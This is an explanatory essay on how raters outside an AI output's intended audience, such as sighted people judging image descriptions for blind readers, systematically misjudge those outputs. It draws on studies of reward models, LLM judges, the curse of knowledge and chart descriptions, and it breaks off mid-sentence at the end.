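# When people outside the intended audience misjudge AI outputs made for that audience

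## Who rates AI outputs, and whom are the outputs for?

Much of what AI systems produce is for a particular audience: image descriptions for blind people, captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) viewers, simplified texts for language learners, answers for children, summaries for doctors. Researchers and developers usually evaluate these outputs by asking people to rate them, and the raters often come from outside the audience. It matters whether these outsiders judge as the audience would, because the ratings are used to compare systems and developers use many of them to train new ones.

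The people who rate image descriptions can differ from the people who use them. A picture on a web page can carry a short description, called alt text, which sighted visitors normally never see. Screen readers, which turn pages into speech or braille, give this text to blind or low-vision (BLV) visitors in place of the picture. For *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues recruited 59 sighted people to rate such descriptions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Each rater read a Wikipedia article with a description of its picture, then scored the description on several five-point scales, including overall quality and how well they could imagine the picture from it. The picture then appeared, and the rater could change most of the scores. Sighted raters can check a description against the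 picture, which the BLV readers it is written for cannot do, but they have probably never had to rely on a description to follow a page. Kreiss and colleagues also recruited 16 BLV raters and treated their scores as the main evidence of what BLV users need. Many evaluations don't include raters from the intended audience.

The *target population* of an output is the group of people it is for, and a *target user* is a member of that group. An *outside rater* judges the output without belonging to the group. Many outside raters are *crowdworkers*, whom an online platform pays per task, usually without checking for special expertise or need. Outside raters can still judge some things well. For example, a sighted rater can readily notice that a description mentions a dog when the picture shows a fox. *Rater-population mismatch* is a difference between raters and target users that affects how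 they judge the output. Sight is such a difference when raters judge how useful the description would be to someone who cannot see the picture.

The harm a mismatch does depends on the kind of error it causes. *Random error* varies from rater to rater (one is tired, another is generous) and averages out as raters are added. *Systematic error* is shared by a whole group. If all sighted raters undervalue the same sort of detail, a thousand of them will reach the same wrong answer as ten, but it will look more certain.

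### How judgements become scores and training data

The simplest method is the rating scale. In text simplification, where a system rewrites a passage in easier language, raters commonly score each output for simplicity, fluency and how well it preserves the meaning. Researchers average these scores over a fixed set of test items to get the system's benchmark score.

A second method is pairwise choice, in which the rater sees two answers to the same request and picks one. For *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), 1,085 people did this through Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants, and three of them judged each item. Records of such choices are called *preference data*. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a collection from 3,603 people in five countries, who were told to follow their own opinion rather than an outside standard. That instruction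 is sensible if the raters are the users, but otherwise it collects the opinions of the wrong people.

People can also judge in advance by writing references, which are examples of what a good output would contain. Software then scores each AI output by its similarity to them. Whoever writes the references decides what is worth mentioning, so the outsider's view enters before there is any output to rate. Sighted crowdworkers wrote the answers in VizWiz, a widely used dataset of photographs and questions from BLV people. According to *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026), these workers were reportedly unsure what visual information BLV people would find most useful, and they agreed unanimously on the answer to only 9% of the questions.

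Some newer metrics compare the text with the image directly, without references. Researchers train others on human ratings. Outsiders' judgments still influence both kinds. Kreiss and colleagues point out that developers often judge the first kind by how well it tracks sighted people's ratings, and *LENS* (2022), an automatic metric for text simplification, was trained on ratings by university students. Once built, such a metric can score any number of new systems with no further human involvement.

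A *reward model* takes this a step further. It is a model trained on preference data to predict which output raters would prefer. The standard recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. Every output has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

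P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an output's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. To build the reward model, developers change the last stage of a language model so that it produces a single number, then adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each recorded choice pushes the chosen output's score up and the rejected output's score down. Developers can then train a second model to produce outputs that score highly.

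The formula has no term for who made each choice. It gives a blind or low-vision (BLV) user's choice the same weight as a sighted crowdworker's, and a high score means only that an output would probably win among people like the raters. Outsiders' preferences can enter a system this way.

An *LLM judge* is a language model used in place of a person to rate or compare outputs against criteria the researcher provides. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on language generation from four conferences. The share using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge across the whole period, only 254 explicitly compared it with human judgements. In those comparisons, the judges agreed with people moderately well on overall quality and poorly on whether an output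 was useful for its task. If the people in a comparison were outside the intended audience, even close agreement would not show that the judge rates outputs as that audience would.

### Why target users are missing

Who rates AI outputs depends a good deal on money and time. *Contextualized Evaluations* paid its Prolific raters $15 an hour. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) paid four accessibility specialists 120 Swiss francs an hour to rate images meant to accompany simplified text. Specialists are also few and busy, so a study that needs doctors or lawyers cannot quickly recruit a thousand of them. Target users without professional training can be just as hard to find. Kreiss and colleagues recruited their 16 BLV participants through email lists. They say the number is small because blind people are a small part of the population and the big crowd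 platforms are inaccessible to them.

There is some data to support the second reason, though it is old. Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017), in *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, ran an automatic checker over 100 surveys on Mechanical Turk, and only two met the most basic level of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard. The usual fault was a form field with no label in the page's code. A sighted worker can see that the word "Gender" goes with the buttons beside it, but a screen reader can't connect the two. Some barriers were unrelated to the work itself. In one audio transcription task, which a blind person could otherwise have done, all the instructions were in an image without alt text.

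Disabled people work on these platforms, but the platforms and tasks often don't suit them. Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues (2015), in *Accessible Crowdwork?*, surveyed 631 disabled adults and interviewed 17 disabled workers and job coaches. They found that the design of the work unintentionally excluded some people and could harm workers' reputations on the platform. Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk*, found that time limits often ignored disabled workers' needs. These barriers probably also keep disabled workers out of later studies, because researchers select raters by reputation. *Contextualized Evaluations* required a 99% approval rate and 500 earlier accepted submissions, so a worker who loses a few tasks to a time limit or an unlabelled button may never see a study like it.

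Crowd platforms may have improved since, and they do have some target users. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reports a survey of 106 visually impaired people found through Prolific's "no vision" filter. The filter also let through some people without visual impairments, whom the researchers had to remove. Researchers can therefore recruit blind and low-vision people on a crowd platform, but they have to look for them deliberately and then check that the participants are visually impaired.

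Researchers can't recruit children through Prolific, which admits only people over 18 and forbids studies with child participants. It also accepts residents of only certain countries, most of them rich and none of them in Africa. Researchers then add their own language filters. *Contextualized Evaluations* required fluent English. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which compared literary passages by people and by AI, took its 131 lay judges only from college-educated people born in the United States or the United Kingdom. That filter is defensible for literary prose, but for a text written for English learners it would exclude nearly all of the intended readers.

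*NaviNote* (2026), which presents a navigation tool for BLV people, observes that most crowdsourcing tools treat BLV users as people who request help rather than contribute knowledge. A researcher in the habit of thinking this way may not consider asking them to rate anything.

### How common the practice is

It is hard to say who rates outputs for the training of large commercial models, because developers publish little about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) looked for details of how Google chose and screened the raters who produced preference data for its early Gemini models, and found only general statements. Public datasets also rarely include detailed information about their raters, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026).

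In *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, Aljedaani and Mollik (2026) review studies that use language models to make websites usable for disabled people, for instance by writing alt text or repairing faulty code. They conclude that many of these studies rely on authors, students or developers, often as stand-ins for end users. The abstract gives the number of studies as 38, but the methods and tables cover 33. Of those 33, nine list blind or low-vision (BLV) or deaf or hard-of-hearing (DHH) participants, 12 list only other people, and 12 report no participants. The nine could be ten, because one study tested a lecture assistant for BLV students on 12 "students" who may have been BLV themselves. In each of two studies, the only participants were two of its authors. Some of the nine included very few BLV or DHH people. One, for example, tested alt text for scientific images with 34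 students and one low-vision user.

Not all of the other 24 studies needed disabled participants. Software can check colour contrast, for example, because WCAG sets a numerical threshold for it. But the most frequent problem in the review, which 21 studies address, is missing or vague alt text. Software can detect when alt text is missing, but the people who rely on it should judge whether it is too vague to be useful.

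An earlier review, *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai, 2024), found a lower figure in a random sample of 100 papers from 2017 to 2022, each proposing an AI-based aid for visually impaired people. Of these, 85 showed a working demonstration or examples, 27 included tests on people, and 16 had at least one visually impaired participant. Some of the others used blindfolded sighted people. The two reviews differ too much in scope for the gap between their figures to show a trend.

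The pattern extends beyond disability. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 systems that people operate through a language model. Of the 13 papers from language-processing venues that included a user evaluation, three recruited experts in the relevant field. The others used crowdworkers or students, or did not describe their participants' background. This count is weaker evidence than the accessibility reviews, because a few of the tools were for the general public and some of the crowdworkers may well have been target users. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automatically generated Wikipedia content, lists ten studies whose raters, typically crowdworkers or students, had no Wikipedia experience or were not chosen for it.

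There is no comparable tally for text simplification, but two papers describe the usual practice. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) states that most participants in comprehensibility studies are people without disabilities, or crowdworkers who weren't screened for membership in the target group. *On the Ethical Considerations of Text Simplification* (2022) adds that most studies don't define "simpler" for raters and rely on them to use their own idea of it. A fluent graduate's idea of simple may differ greatly from a struggling reader's.

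### Correct, liked and helpful

When a rater gives a description four out of five for "quality", the score can reflect at least three things: whether the description is correct, whether its users like it, and whether it helps them. Different people are qualified to judge each one.

Correctness should be judged by people who can see the evidence, and they may well be outside the intended audience. Part of the sighted raters' job in Kreiss and colleagues' study was to flag false statements. But raters' general preferences are a poor test of correctness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites 2024 research in which people giving feedback under-reported factual errors and were swayed by how assertive an answer sounded.

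Only target users can report whether they like an output. An outside rater who answers that question is either giving their own opinion or guessing at the target users'.

Users can also be wrong about whether an output helps them. Finding out requires a *task-based test*, which measures what a person understands or can do with an output instead of asking for an opinion. For example, a researcher might ask patients who have read a simplified leaflet when to take their tablets. Such tests are less common than ratings. Ma and colleagues found 25 papers that quantitatively measured how a system performed in use, and in eight of those, users' own ratings were the only quantitative measure. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) also describes rigorous studies of whether simplification improves comprehension as relatively scarce.

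Even when the intended readers rate a text, their ratings may not match how well they understand it. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment* describes an earlier study by Saggion and colleagues in which target readers thought well of the simplified texts, but measurements showed no significant difference in how well they understood them.

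## Why do outside raters misjudge, and why does their agreement not reveal it?

A simple model puts numbers on the difference between systematic and random error. Take the true value of an output to be the average score its target users would give it. An outside rater's score is then the sum of three parts:

rating = value to the user + error shared by the group + individual error

The individual error is random. If it has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², averaging k independent raters cuts that variance to σ²/k. The shared error, b, is systematic and the same in every rating, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/k, which never falls below b² however many raters there are.

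Suppose target users would rate output A at 4.0 and output B at 3.4. Outsiders rate B as users do, but they all rate A 0.9 points lower, perhaps because it contains details that only the users need. As more outsiders rate the outputs, their averages approach 3.1 for A and 3.4 for B, which reverses the users' ranking. If individual errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and different people rate each output, the chances are as follows.

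| Raters per output | Outsiders wrongly favour B | Target users rightly favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 66% |
| 5 | 68% | 83% |
| 50 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 500 | almost always | almost always |

In the example, five target users per output would usually pick the better output, but 500 outsiders per output almost never would. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of how to combine human and machine decisions, states that majority votes work only if individuals are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. The outsiders don't meet the first condition. With one outsider per output, the outputs end up in the right order only 42% of the time, so adding more outsiders makes the result worse.

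A shared error can change a ranking only if it affects some outputs more than others. If outsiders took 0.9 points off both outputs, A would still score higher, but a developer who wanted to know whether A was good enough to release would get the wrong answer.

### Agreement among raters

Researchers commonly check ratings by measuring how far the raters agree. When all the raters are outsiders, this check can't detect an error they share. The shared error can even make the ratings look more reliable. One common measure of reliability is the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between outputs rather than from individual error. If the outputs' value to users has a variance of 0.25 and individual error has a variance of 1, reliability is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Now suppose the outsiders also share a preference for long answers, which is unrelated to value and adds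 another 0.25 of variance between outputs. Reliability rises to 0.50/1.50, or 0.33, even though the ratings have become less accurate.

According to *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, annotators may agree closely when they label students' engagement, yet a system trained on their labels may still miss students who are engaged but quiet.

Low agreement doesn't show whether outside raters are misjudging either. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), crowdworkers rated other people's conversations with recommender systems. Their ratings depended much more on how strict the rater was than on which conversation was being rated. Even after a correction for strictness, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.12 to 0.30. Averaging enough of these ratings could give a stable score, but it might not match what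 the people in the conversations thought. Agreement can also be low because raters have different standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that clinical experts who rated AI responses about mental health differed in consistent directions, so their average was a midpoint that none of them held.

Shared errors are easier to measure where each question has a trusted answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten LLM judges choose between pairs of answers and recorded which judges were wrong on which pairs. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

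n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. By this formula, no number of judges with that correlation could match five independent judges. More accurate judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

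People share errors too. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 6,608 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. When the most accurate tenth were put in groups of three, all three members were wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Forecasters with the same training shared no extra errors. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than people on different teams, although the teams may not have been formed at random. If the same holds for rating, outsiders' shared errors come less from following the same instructions than from having the same information, such as a picture the users can't see.

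### Correlation with users

A stronger check compares outsiders' scores with those of some target users, but a high correlation can still hide an important error. If the example also included four weaker systems, which users and outsiders both rated at 1.4, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.9, the correlation between the two groups' average scores across all six systems would be 0.94. The outsiders would still rank the users' favourite second. Most of the correlation comes from the four weak systems, which are easy to rank, but developers mainly want to know which of the two good systems is better.

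Correlation also does not measure how high the scores are. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine language models rate how far AI could help with the tasks in British jobs. The models ranked jobs similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of jobs that scored above the midpoint of the scale ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across models. Henseke and colleagues use much the same measurement model as the one above, and say their data cannot identify an error common to all nine raters. If every rater scores half a point too high, the ratings look exactly as they would if the true value were half a point higher.

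To find an error that outside raters share, researchers need scores from target users and must examine how the two sets of scores differ. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compares examiners with a Bland–Altman analysis, which plots the difference between two raters' scores against their average. The mean difference shows whether one rater is generally harsher, and the plot shows whether the gap is larger for weak or strong work. For outside raters, researchers should also split the plot by type of output, since the overall mean may hide a penalty on one type. Once researchers know the shared error, they can sometimes correct for it statistically.

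### Where the shared error comes from

**The rater has information that the user lacks.** A sighted person who can see a picture may fill the gaps in its description without noticing them. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, review experiments that isolate this effect. In one, people saw pictures that were covered except for a small, often uninformative part. Those who had already seen the whole picture overestimated how likely a newcomer was to guess what it was. In another, a blurred image gradually became clear, and people who knew what it showed overestimated how early others would recognise it. Outsiders with extra information will therefore probably overrate how much users can learn from an output.

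The obvious remedy is to hide the information, as Kreiss and colleagues did when they collected a first set of scores before showing the picture. This may also be the best remedy for LLM judges. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play a character who couldn't hear or understand something other people said. The models could read the words, along with a note on what the character could perceive. To account for lucky guesses, Zhang compared how often replies contained the hidden fact with how often they contained a different fact from a matching scene. The gap would be 100 percentage points if models always revealed the hidden fact. For 11 open-weight models, it was 67 points when the character didn't know the language and 72 when the character couldn't hear. Yet when asked separately, most of the models correctly said what the character could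 perceive.

Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made it much less often when it reasoned longer. Changes to the prompt's layout and wording raised the gap from near zero to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 13 for Sonnet. Leaving the hidden words out of the prompt stopped the problem. Zhang studied role-play rather than rating, but an LLM judge has a similar task when it has the picture and must score a description as a blind reader would.

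**The rater can't unlearn what they know.** Researchers can cover a picture, but they can't remove a fluent reader's vocabulary or a doctor's training. People who know something find it hard to judge how things look to someone who doesn't, a bias psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. In one classic experiment Ghrear and colleagues describe, people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who knew the outcome thought uninformed readers would be more likely to predict it. Warnings and cash rewards for accuracy do not remove the bias. One possible cause is that when an answer comes to mind easily, people take that as a sign that it is easy for everyone.

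The effect may be modest in adults. Some of the evidence comes from false-belief tasks, in which people predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) retested an earlier finding from such a task in seven large experiments. They found an effect in the same direction but less than half the size originally estimated, and they suggest that its importance in everyday life may need reconsidering. Even a small bias can still reverse a close ranking if all the raters share it.

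The bias seems to affect only people who know more than the person they are judging. In an experiment with three- to five-year-olds, children who knew what was inside a toy overestimated a puppet's knowledge of it, while children who didn't know were not biased towards thinking the puppet ignorant. If adults are similar, experts who rate for beginners should overestimate how clear a text is to them, but this bias shouldn't make beginners who rate for experts underestimate it.

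**The outputs are too easy for the rater to tell apart.** A fluent reader may find two simplified texts equally effortless and give both 5 out of 5, even though a learner would manage one and give up on the other. When raters share this error, both texts score at the top of the scale and the difference is lost. Such ceilings are common. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that in SummEval, a widely used set of rated machine-written summaries, people gave 5 out of 5 in 88% of fluency ratings and 89% of consistency ratings. Most of the summaries may simply have been fluent and consistent, and the figures don't show whether other readers' scores would have varied more. A ceiling also limited what a study of readers with intellectual disabilities could show. Raters at a ceiling usually give identical scores, which is easy to mistake for reliable judgement.

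**The rater reacts to surface fluency.** *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes research by Wu and Aji in which both people and LLM judges rated well-written answers with factual errors above correct answers that were short or ungrammatical. Target users can make this mistake too. Their judgments differ from the raters' when they know the subject better, as doctors do with a medical summary, or when they have to act on the answer and so discover that it is wrong.

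LLM judges may react to appearance more strongly than people. In a small test for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and preferred the version with formatting such as headings and bullet points 57% of the time. Four of the five LLM judges preferred the formatted version more strongly. With only two people, the margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points either way.

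**The rater applies their own taste or a stereotype of the user.** An outsider has little else to go on when predicting what someone else would like. Using one's own preferences can work when the two people are alike, as couples tend to be. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had given their own. Outside raters often differ from users on the preference they are trying to predict, so this approach works badly for them. If they notice the difference and try to correct for it, they may rely on a stereotype, which could be even less accurate than their own taste.

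### Does it help to imagine the user's view?

Telling raters to put themselves in the user's place may not make them more accurate. Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments in which participants had to recognise emotions from eyes, faces or posture, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, or predict the preferences of partners and strangers. Overall, those told to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than those without the instruction, by 0.23 standard deviations. They relied somewhat less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. Yet when Eyal and colleagues described tests of this kind to 336 crowdworkers, 68% predicted that the instruction would help.

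The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one person predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some used any method they liked, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the questions.

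| What the predictor did first | Exact answers predicted, out of 20 | Confidence, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 7.05 |
| Asked about half the questions | 6.35 and 7.43 (two groups) | 6.65 and 7.00 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.60 | 7.55 |

The fall from 4.90 to 3.95 could be due to chance, but people who had imagined their partner's day were also further from the right answers on average, and that difference was significant. Confidence was about the same in every group, and people typically thought they had got 14 answers right when they had got six. An outside rater's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have understood the users.

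Asking helped only with the questions the couple had discussed. This is partly because the researchers had chosen questions whose answers were unrelated. But it suggests that a rater who has talked to deaf viewers about caption speed, for example, won't necessarily know what they think about speaker labels. Everyone in the experiments was already trying to predict what someone else thought or felt, so the results show that being told to take that person's perspective didn't help, not that thinking about other people is useless.

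### Does it help to simulate a disability?

Raters could try to experience the user's situation, for example by wearing a blindfold. Some developers already test products this way. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a test of an aid for visually impaired people in which all 20 participants were sighted and blindfolded. But a blindfolded person experiences only what the first minutes of blindness are like, without the years that blind users have had to learn how to manage.

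*Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015) tested what people conclude from simulating blindness. More than 100 students took part, according to *When walking a mile in their shoes hurts, doesn't help* (Lock, 2015), a university news report on the study. Some wore blindfolds while doing tasks such as walking down a hallway, filling a glass from a pitcher and sorting coins. Afterwards they judged blind people less capable of work and independent living than did students who had simulated another impairment, simulated nothing or only watched someone else. They also expected to adapt to blindness more slowly themselves. A rater with these beliefs might well favour descriptions that explain too much.

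Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017), in *Crip For A Day*, ran two experiments, with 60 and 50 students, on simulations of several disabilities. Students felt warmer towards disabled people afterwards. In the second experiment they also felt more pity and more discomfort about interacting with them. Other evidence is more favourable to simulation. Ma and Mak (2022), in *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs*, combined 12 studies in which people simulated impaired mobility, for example by using wheelchairs or crutches. Attitudes to social inclusion improved slightly in five studies, and stereotyping had fallen in three that followed participants up. Fear and anxiety rose sharply, but only two studies measured them. Simulation may improve some attitudes, but none of this work tested whether it makes people better at judging what disabled users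 need.

Comparisons of blind and blindfolded product testers come closer to that question. In *Can blindfolded users replace blind ones in product testing?*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested glasses that simulate eye contact during conversation, using 20 blind-sighted pairs and 20 blindfolded-sighted pairs. Communication quality, measured by questionnaire, was significantly higher for the blindfolded participants. In earlier studies that they review, blind people instead did better than blindfolded ones with a navigation system and recognised tactile symbols much faster. Some other comparisons found no significant difference, but a few of these were very small. Since blindfolded testers can do better or worse than blind ones depending on the task, no single correction would make their results usable.

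### How well can outsiders read what someone feels?

An outsider who guesses whether users like an output is guessing at a private state. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people and language models infer writers' emotions from their social media posts. The 729 posts came from 123 people in the United States, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their own posts expressed. Six crowdworkers and five language models then labelled the posts. For each post, three of the crowdworkers shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

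Li and colleagues compared the majority label with the author's for each emotion, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.45. Outsiders did well when the wording was explicit, as when a grateful author wrote "thank you", but badly when it wasn't. For example, one author introduced a pet dove in a plain sentence with a smiley and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Many errors remained when the researchers merged the categories into seven broad ones, so outsiders were not just confusing similar emotions.

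The language models beat the human annotators on every emotion except grief, sadness and curiosity, where annotators who resembled the author did as well or better. Averaged across emotions, the models caught 50% of the emotions that authors reported, against 29% for annotators who resembled the author and 24% for those who didn't. When any of the three groups named an emotion, it was right a little under 40% of the time, so the models' advantage came from missing fewer emotions. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

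The models also agreed with each other more than the human annotators did. For a typical emotion, all five models gave the same answer on 84% of posts, while the annotators were unanimous on 70%. Much of this was probably agreement that a rare emotion was absent, which is easy to get right. Still, it shows that a panel can be nearly unanimous and match the posts' authors only moderately well.

The authors' labels are not a perfect standard. Li and colleagues thought 9.2% of the labels had no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them because nobody else can check what an author felt. The study is also about reading emotions, not rating AI outputs, so its figures don't directly apply to such ratings.

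Human annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race did only slightly better than the others, averaging 0.30 against 0.28 on a 0-to-1 score that penalizes both missed and wrongly named emotions. Telling the language models these details about the author also made a statistically detectable difference, but their typical score barely changed.

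## Do sighted raters misjudge image descriptions written for blind people?

Sighted raters misjudge these descriptions to some extent. They can usually tell a good description from a bad one, and their ratings broadly follow those of blind and low-vision (BLV) people. But the two groups disagree about how much detail a description should have and, for charts, what kind of information it should contain. Few studies have had both groups judge the same descriptions, and those that did had few BLV raters.

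### Where the two groups agree

Kreiss and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, with the 59 sighted and 16 BLV raters described earlier. They paired each of 18 pictures with three different Wikipedia articles. A photograph of a church, for example, appeared with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowdworkers, not AI, wrote 272 descriptions for readers who couldn't see the pictures. The crowdworkers had no instructions about what to include, and their descriptions averaged 25 words.

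The sighted raters scored these first, and the 68 descriptions with the most ratings then went to the BLV raters. Each BLV rater scored 17 of them, so every description received four BLV ratings. Both groups answered five questions:

- How good is the description overall?
- How well can you imagine the picture from it?
- Does it include the details that matter for this article?
- Does it avoid details that don't matter?
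- How well does the picture fit the article?

BLV and sighted raters' average scores were significantly correlated on all five questions. In both groups, overall ratings depended on being able to imagine the picture and finding the details relevant to the article. Among BLV raters, these two factors predicted the overall score about equally well.

A later study of AI descriptions, *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024), supports the finding about relevance. The researchers had GPT-4V describe pictures with and without information from the surrounding web page. On a page selling a sofa, the model described the whole room when given only the picture, but focused on the sofa when also given the page information. Twelve blind and low-vision participants rated the descriptions that used the page information significantly higher for quality, relevance,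 plausibility and how well they could imagine the picture.

Seeing the picture made less difference than research on the curse of knowledge might suggest. In Kreiss and colleagues' study, sighted raters' scores correlated with blind and low-vision raters' scores in much the same way before and after the picture appeared. But this was a weak test, because the sighted raters could see their first scores when they gave the second, and many may have kept them. People who see the picture from the start, as raters usually do, might judge differently.

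### Sighted raters were indifferent to length

Blind and low-vision (BLV) raters tended to give longer descriptions higher overall scores, while sighted raters' scores showed no link with length. Length accounted for about 15% of the variation in BLV raters' scores, a correlation of about 0.39.

Blind and low-vision (BLV) raters valued longer descriptions, but sighted raters were indifferent to length. Sighted raters' scores didn't fall as descriptions got longer, as they would have if the raters had penalised length. Indifference affects rankings differently from a penalty. Suppose BLV readers would give a description 3.8, and 4.2 if it had one more sentence of detail. Raters who penalised length would prefer the shorter version. Indifferent raters would score the two versions about equally, and adding more such raters wouldn't change that. Something else would then decide between the versions,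 such as slightly smoother wording or a developer's preference for short outputs. Kreiss and colleagues note that popular guidelines often recommend short descriptions, and suggest that this advice may be connected with sighted people's indifference to length.

The study can't show that BLV readers want length itself, because the researchers didn't experimentally vary the length of descriptions, and the longer ones probably contained more useful detail. It also can't show how long is too long. The longest description had 541 characters, roughly a short paragraph, and an AI model can easily write several times as much.

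The result also may not apply to people with low vision, who can see part of a picture and may want something different from its description. Only one of the 16 BLV raters described themselves as having low vision. The others were totally or nearly blind, or could perceive only light.

### For charts, the groups wanted different information

Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, found a clearer disagreement between blind and sighted readers. They collected 2,147 sentences from people describing charts and sorted them into four levels, from how the chart is drawn to what might explain the data. Then they chose 15 charts and put together four descriptions of each, one per level. Thirty blind readers ranked the four descriptions of each chart from least to most useful. Ninety sighted readers did the same for five charts each, so every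 chart had 30 rankings from each group.

The table shows which levels each group tended to rank as most and least useful. The examples paraphrase descriptions of a chart of COVID-19 deaths by age.

| Level | Example | Blind readers | Sighted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How the chart is drawn | The vertical axis shows the death rate, from 0 to 15% | Least useful | Least useful |
| 2. Statistics and comparisons | The death rate is highest among people aged 80 and over | Most useful | Least useful |
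| 3. Overall patterns | The death rate climbs with age, especially from the forties | Most useful | Most useful |
| 4. Explanation and context | Older people have weaker immunity and more other illnesses | Least useful | Most useful |

Blind and sighted readers agreed about overall patterns and about how the chart is drawn, but disagreed about statistics and explanations. This disagreement could reverse the ranking of two systems, because sighted readers would tend to favour one that explains the figures and blind readers one that reports them.

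The readers' comments help explain the difference. Nineteen of the 30 blind readers firmly opposed including the writer's interpretation or commentary. One wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading anyone else's analysis. Of the 90 sighted readers, 37 said the most useful descriptions told a story, drew a conclusion or offered deeper insight, and only four said descriptions should leave such material out. A sighted reader can get the figures from the chart, so a description that repeats them adds little, but that description may be a blind reader's only source for them.

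Readers within each group disagreed about which description was most useful. Blind readers ranked the account of how the chart is drawn first 101 times, and sighted readers did so 87 times. Some blind readers said this information was nearly useless alone but valuable alongside the other levels of description, and 12 of the 30 said the best description would combine several levels, which the ranking task didn't offer as an option.

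Lundgard and Satyanarayan asked all readers what would be most useful in a description of the chart. They didn't ask sighted readers to judge on blind people's behalf, so the sighted readers weren't making a mistake. But a developer who uses sighted readers' answers to choose descriptions for blind people may choose badly. Sighted raters might have answered differently if they had known the descriptions were for blind people, but the evidence on perspective-taking gives little reason to expect that they would have been much more accurate.

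Some of the gap may also come from differences other than sight. The researchers recruited the blind readers through friends and Twitter and the sighted readers through Prolific. A bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 60% of the blind readers and 40% of the sighted ones. Still, differences in education don't obviously explain why only one group would want commentary.

In 2021, software could produce the first two levels far more easily than the other two, and Lundgard and Satyanarayan thought only people could write the explanations. Language models now write these explanations readily, so developers can more easily give them to blind readers, many of whom don't want them.

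### How automatic scores can favour sighted preferences

Kapur and Kreiss (2024), in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*, tested whether scores based on similarity to human-written references agree better with sighted or BLV raters. They examined three common metrics, all of which other researchers first developed for translation or summarisation:

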